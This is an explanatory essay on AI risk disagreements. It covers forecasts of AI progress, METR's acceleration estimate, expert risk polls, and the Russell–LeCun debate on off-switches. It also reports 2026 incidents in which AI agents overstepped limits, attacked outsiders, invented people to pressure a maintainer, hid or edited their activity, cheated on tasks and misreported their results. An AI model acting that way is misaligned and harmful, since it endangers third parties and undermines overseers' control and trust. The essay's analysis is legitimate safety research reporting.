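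## How much depends on how fast AI advances?

The sceptics and the worried participants whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together in 2023 both expected AI to outperform people in most fields by 2100. They were about 400 years apart on when it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Speed therefore looks like a good candidate for the source of their disagreement about extinction, but it covers at least three questions:

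- Can existing methods produce AI that does research as well as the best human researchers?
- Would such AI make its own development much faster?
- How long will companies, governments and the public take to put new abilities to use?

How capable AI becomes, how much it speeds up its own development, and how quickly people adopt it are separate questions. AI might match the best scientists but barely speed up its own development, because experiments need scarce computer chips. It might also improve very quickly while hospitals take ten years to adopt it.

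### The case for gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case that society will have time to adapt to AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like "a separate species". They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI, and someone could accept the description but doubt the prediction.

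The prediction relies on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the distinction with legal work. Training a better language model is an invention. Building a legal research tool on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor count most progress in generative AI so far as invention. A new model can appear within months, but a law firm still has to find out whether a tool built on it makes up cases, retrain its lawyers and decide who answers for mistakes. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

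In September 2026 Narayanan applied similar reasoning to AI research, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research and development AI was doing. Some readers took the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was coming. Narayanan replied that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that even an automated process may not produce faster progress. For example, many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

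Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to intervene. But he thinks "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people, could break human control, and that regulators would do better to target it than to limit computing power. His view here is close to that of people who fear fast progress, and he differs from them mainly on how near the danger is.

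### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and explain why they think a middle ground is hard to find. In that scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence, both within 2027. They wrote one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which companies slow down. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

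The group has since revised its forecasts several times, in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change to the forecasts.

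The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the most bullish member of the group had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

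### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, had sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

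Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same result. METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of the increase is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which by the same calculation implies an AI-driven speed-up between 1.24 and 2.6. Including models from every developer lowered METR's benchmark estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

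Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. That is a fair question, since people and AI improve the company's next model together. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

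The AI Futures Project also extrapolated several other trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent, since several start from recent measurements at the same company. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides broader evidence and found strong signs of acceleration by April in three of its four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A better method can therefore speed up progress even if AI did little to invent it.

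METR's result weakens one part of Narayanan's argument, because automation at Anthropic does seem to have come with faster progress. It doesn't weaken the part about a bottleneck, because METR measured well-specified tasks and Narayanan's bottleneck is work that nobody can specify well. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's staff saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck like Narayanan's might become visible only once AI had taken over nearly everything else. It may also become harder to detect, since METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

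### How much the risk changes with the pace

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Respondents considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

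| Progress up to 2030 | Median expert's risk by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a person's view of speed should affect their view of risk. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the risk by 2100 is about

*p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%.

Someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely, with *p* at 0.2, gets a risk of 3.6%, while someone who is nearly sure of it, with *p* at 0.9, gets 9.2%. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of about two and a half, although their views about speed are almost opposite.

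The formula leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress, and combining medians may not give the median of the experts' overall estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 3% if it is rapid, a second says 0% and 10%, and a third says 10% and 20%. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP. If all three think slow and rapid progress are equally likely, the formula gives 6%, but their overall estimates are 2.5%, 5% and 15%, with a median of 5%. The error could be larger if the people who expect rapid progress also think it more dangerous.

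Even if rapid progress were certain, the estimated risk would be only 10%, well below the median of 25% among the safety leaders who answered the February 2026 summit survey. But the two figures measure different risks. The 10% is for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which could leave billions of survivors. The safety leaders were estimating the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and disempowerment might kill nobody.

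It is still useful to pretend that they do. A safety leader who puts the chance of rapid progress at 90% would have to put the risk under rapid progress at about 27.6%, nearly three times the panel's median, to reach 25% overall. The table shows the effect of changing each belief separately, with the risk under slow progress kept at 2%.

| Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk if *p* = 0.2 | Overall risk if *p* = 0.9 |
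|---|---|---|
| 10% (LEAP's median expert) | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 27.6% (hypothetical safety leader) | 7.1% | 25% |

For someone who accepts the panel's 10%, moving from the lower to the higher chance of rapid progress adds 5.6 percentage points. For the hypothetical safety leader, it adds about 18. Speed changes the estimate most for people who already believe that very capable AI would be dangerous, so it does not account for a fixed share of the gap.

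Even when they assume the same rapid progress, one person puts the risk at 10% and another at nearly 28%. Much of that difference probably comes from different views on whether very capable systems would stay under human control. LEAP's forecasters gave another reason in their written explanations. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress gives society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

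The panel did think smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although in the 2022 tournament superforecasters had put the chance of extinction much lower than AI experts did.

The speed of AI progress also affects some of the issues that ethics critics raise. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly. Without that assumption, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies would stay about the same. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Even a critic who cares only about power and accountability therefore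 has a reason to follow forecasts of AI progress.

None of these comparisons measures what a deliberate slowdown would achieve. In LEAP's slow world, progress might be slow because the technology has stalled. If governments instead agreed to hold back a technology that could advance quickly, the risks might be different, such as a rival country ignoring the agreement.

### How past forecasts have done

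Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

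| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
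| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economic output and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Forecasters were least accurate about AI's capabilities and most accurate about the wider economy, where they expected little change. This roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion. But the rows on work and revenue are evidence against a simple version of their view, since people have adopted AI faster than forecasters expected. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026, while *AI 2027* had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company. Adoption can be faster than forecast and still be too small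 to show up in national statistics.

One weakness of Todd's scorecard is that he chose which forecasts to include. Another is that the forecasts are not independent tests, since one unexpectedly good training method could have made most of them too low at once. The scorecard shows that people underestimated AI progress in this period, but that doesn't guarantee they are underestimating it in the next.

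The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Todd quotes a result from Katja Grace's December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model, Claude, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists this proof among several striking results from a single week.

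The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. Todd was wrong too, having given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Such errors weaken a common reason for not worrying about AI risk, that AGI is too far away. Anyone who based that view on the same expectations about the pace of progress as the 2054 estimate now has less reason to hold it. The errors are also a reason to doubt AI researchers' other long-range guesses, including the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, which could be too high or too low.

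Some academics have changed their minds for this reason. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he and many others in his field used to say warning signs would come before any AI takeover, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, hacking websites and solving Millennium Prize problems. He thinks even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed twenty years ago, and points out that these things have now happened. He is impatient with people who dismiss each new sign and wait for the next.

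Aaronson is describing attitudes from memory, so we can't tell from his account how many academics held this view or have abandoned it. But anyone who did say "wake me up when that happens" has a reason to reconsider. Narayanan and Kapoor can more easily keep their position because they based it on how slowly people adopt inventions.

### Can AI invent a new training method?

A model that succeeds at mathematics won't necessarily succeed at AI research. A computer can check formal proofs, so a model can make thousands of attempts and get immediate feedback on each. Many AI experiments take days, use expensive chips and give ambiguous results. Someone also has to decide which questions justify the time and expense.

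*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of the whole process. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips. Without internet access, the models had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing method. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent human-written paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

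Neither model's technique came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy older methods. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the extra time and excluding gains from outside the rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

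Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its own. People would therefore have to check everything such a model reported, which reduces the time it saves. A company might remove this form of Narayanan's human bottleneck by building more honest models.

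Newer models did better but had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models fully solved the task, since they had trouble carrying out the idea even when they had the right one.

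The test has an important limitation as a comparison with people, because the human technique is a published success and nobody knows how many other researchers spent as much computing power on ideas that failed. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to human researchers who had not read the paper. Owen and Bye also used only one technique and a few models, and they stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

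Their result is compatible with METR's. AI can greatly speed up a company's research by writing code, running experiments and analysing data while people still supply most of the new ideas. Whether the speed-up grows depends on how soon AI can supply those ideas too. Results on ordinary office work also suggest that scores on standard tests exaggerate what models can do alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

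### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

People who know this evidence still disagree by decades. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI research is enough like mathematics for the same methods to work.

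A panel of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates in April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation, 2040, falls in between. Erdil gave it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
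|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
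| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

The panel answered before AI's results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, so its estimates may already be out of date. It also assumed that the milestone would come this century, and without that assumption its medians might be later. The wording also leads to later dates, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the milestone. Grace's respondents in 2023 likewise expected AI to master every task about 70 years before every occupation.

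Erdil gave about a 20% probability to progress much faster than his median forecast, with an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is close to LEAP's rapid scenario, apart from the physical tasks, and with *p* at 0.2 the formula gives a risk of 3.6%. The AI Futures Project's highest figure, 65%, gives 7.2%, although its forecast ends three years before LEAP's scenario does. Using the panel's estimates of danger, moving from Erdil's forecast to the AI Futures Project's only about doubles the risk.

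## Will AI systems act against their makers' wishes, and can failures be undone?

Setting aside how fast AI will progress, much of the disagreement is about whether very capable AI would stay under human control. Many sceptics doubt that a system would work against its makers unless somebody built it to. They also expect engineers to find and repair faults in AI, as they have with earlier technologies. Safety researchers doubt both claims.

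### The argument from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is only one step in a longer argument for expecting a loss of control. It is the second of five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals in the real world over many steps.
2. Whatever its goal, a system will usually be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping people from changing the goal.
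3. A capable system will work this out, or will learn in training to behave as if it had.
4. Its training and instructions won't reliably stop it from using these means.
5. Neither people nor other machines will be able to stop it.

Having a goal doesn't require feelings. A chess program, for example, protects its queen because this helps it win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar behaviour from any system that developers train to succeed at difficult tasks, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book.

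The premise about useful means is most convincing for open-ended goals. A program that only has to sort a list by five o'clock has little use for extra computers, while one told to make as much money as possible could always use more of them.

A system could also have a reason to resist its makers but never do so. Most people could use the money in a bank, but very few rob one. The step from motive to disaster depends on both of the argument's last two premises, which are the ones sceptics attack most.

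### The 2019 debate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't produce such a drive "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

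Russell answered with a toy example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person nearby might switch it off. If the robot can press a button that disables the person, its best plan includes pressing it, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person, so disabling the person has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero.

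LeCun objected that the example leaves out safeguards, which he thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to put in the objective. Zador objected that it leaves out the risk that people retaliate when attacked. Let *c* be a penalty the designers attach to harming someone, and *r* the chance that retaliation stops the robot.

| Robot's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 1 − *p* |
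| Disable the person | 1 − *r* − *c* |
| Block the off switch without hurting anyone | 1 |

The robot now does better by leaving the person alone than by attacking if *r* + *c* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 30%, the risk of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. But if a more capable robot could cut *r* to 1%, the penalty *c* would have to be above 0.09 to protect the person.

The last row comes from Zador, who suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. A penalty for hurting people would not stop a robot from shielding its switch, so the designers would also have to anticipate that case. Russell preferred machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear.

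LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. Designers could add new terms to its objective when they noticed bad behaviour, he said, and a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous AI would beat it if both had similar computing power. He added that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, he said, and the systems then did their task with "no way to spontaneously deviate".

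### What each side left out

Russell's example is correct for the robot he described, but it doesn't show how often real training would produce a system with such a narrow goal, or one that had worked out how to protect that goal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the debate, thought both sides had missed this question. He wrote that they should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it.

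LeCun's argument relies on designers foreseeing bad behaviour or noticing it in time. He mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun called the episode "unremarkable" because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

By the end of their exchange, LeCun and Russell were close to agreeing that designers will make mistakes. LeCun listed points he thought Russell might accept, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of someone accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

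Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. If so, they disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable.

### Repair or no second attempt?

LeCun compared AI to early jetliners, which lost wings, and to early cars, which had no seat belts. He thought AI would be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio replied that each mistake does more harm as systems become more powerful. Smarter agents are also better at exploiting gaps in their objectives, he said, and society might then have little warning.

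Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest version of Bengio's point. They compare a superintelligent system to a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. They think testing earlier systems wouldn't solve the problem, because any AI that people can test without risking extinction operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Methods that worked on the weaker system might therefore fail on the stronger one.

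Kraus doubts that the break between the two will be so clean. If abilities grow gradually, developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Unlike evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an analogy for training, engineers can stop the process, test the result and change it. Cheap AI models could also monitor more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem is different from fixing it, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust.

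The repair strategy needs more than gradual progress. Serious faults have to appear first in a mild form, people have to notice them, and the remedies have to keep working on later systems. A fault that stayed hidden for several generations of systems could defeat the strategy without any sudden jump in ability. However, Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that the old remedies must fail at some threshold.

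Their book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which can prove the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI is behind its attacks. Kraus found this implausible in 2025, and people have so far been more alert than in the story. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman said OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. Developers and governments also test models and publish some of the models' failures, though the tests have missed serious problems.

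### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took actions involving real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

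In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

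AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

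AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, about three days after the behaviour had begun.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise, so its attack could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the situation in a simulation and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25.

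When asked separately, Mythos 5 often said that attacking would harm a real person. Its arguments that the maintainer was fictional were also poor, and it sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Weaker Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so the researchers doubt that Mythos 5 was simply less able to judge the evidence.

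They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

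A model could have a low attack rate without objecting to attacks. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the stated reason was usually a practical obstacle. For the other five models, it was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

### Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had mistakenly left it open. The models ran without the usual cyber filters.

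These incidents affected outsiders. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. An older model, Opus 4.7, misidentified a real company as a fictional target with the same name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model identified its targets as real partway through and stopped, but it usually continued when researchers replayed the episode.

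Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), which attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. Anthropic's researchers found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. They searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

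OpenAI reported more varied cases after the July break-in at Hugging Face. It said some agents had left their restricted test environments, worked together and tampered with OpenAI's own systems. Some had tried to conceal what they were doing, and others had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, but not into Modal's core platform.

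Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). In September, the company began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework. One of the first six concerned the removal of an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

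### Can tests show that a model is misaligned?

Critics of this research caution that a model that recognises a simulation may do things there that it would never do to a real person, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may behave well when it recognises that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The improvement from 60% to almost zero could therefore come from better values, better detection of tests or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. Anthropic has some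 evidence that extra alignment training reduces biased reasoning. But in its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Researchers also rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was mistaken, which shows the danger of taking such statements at face value. Even small changes in a question can affect the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often gave an answer that was inconsistent with their behaviour, but the inconsistency was clear in just three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

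Järviniemi and colleagues accept most of these limits, but they don't think a model's misbehaviour is harmless just because its output calls the situation a simulation. Models in the real incidents also produced such statements, and the statements were false. OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where models were doing real work. A model that mistakenly treats a real situation as simulated could do harm without any hostile intention.

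Another reply to the critics is to look outside tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, most of them probably from real use. According to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, a separate group of researchers counted nearly 700 reported cases of AI agents acting against instructions between October 2025 and March 2026, with a fivefold rise over the period. The rise doesn't show that each agent became less obedient, because reports can also increase when more people use agents or look for misbehaviour.

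Some results favour the sceptics. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four advanced models in the role of coding assistants at an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by two newer models either, but couldn't rule out that the models had recognised they were being tested.

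### Four readings of the incidents

People who accept the same facts about these incidents explain them differently, and their explanations lead to different predictions.

| Reading | Main support | Prediction for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering faults | A wrong setting connected Anthropic's exercises to the internet. | Serious incidents become rare once companies isolate and monitor their tests. |
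| Artefacts of testing | Testers removed filters and set very hard or impossible tasks. | Models stay well behaved in ordinary use, even as they improve. |
| Irresponsible deployment | Companies gave agents broad access and discovered some breaches months later. | Harm grows with the access that companies allow, unless laws or customers restrain them. |
| Early signs of loss of control | Models deceived people and ignored limits in order to finish tasks. | Similar behaviour becomes more successful and harder to detect, even after engineers fix known faults. |

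In their August reports, OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and overly difficult tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Mowshowitz, by contrast, sees early forms of instrumental convergence in models that get around restrictions to complete a task, and calls this the most classic alignment failure of all.

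These readings can all be partly right. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, but also that the models should have behaved better once they were online. Test conditions can't be the whole explanation, because in AISI's exercise Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%).

### Which predictions have come true?

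The incidents support Russell's claim that a system can take harmful steps without any built-in drive to dominate. During its attack, Mythos 5 looked for money, although nobody had given it a desire for money. It needed the money to buy a phone number, which it needed to get an email address and then an account. AISI likewise concluded that its agents deceived people as a by-product of pursuing the task.

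These cases also count against LeCun's confidence in simple safeguards. Anthropic had trained its models to avoid harming people, but here the training wasn't enough. LeCun's remark that AI systems can't spontaneously deviate from their original behaviour was reasonable in 2019, but it no longer holds for agents that work alone for 10 to 34 hours, as Anthropic's did.

His idea of using machines to monitor other machines has worked better. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

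The prediction that more capable models will misbehave more has mixed support. The attack rate rose across the three OpenAI models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, but it fell sharply in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. UK AISI separately found that every model it analysed sometimes cheated on cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend by capability. Training methods seem to matter at least as much as capability. This is encouraging for people who expect to repair AI systems, unless the newer models are just better at recognising tests.

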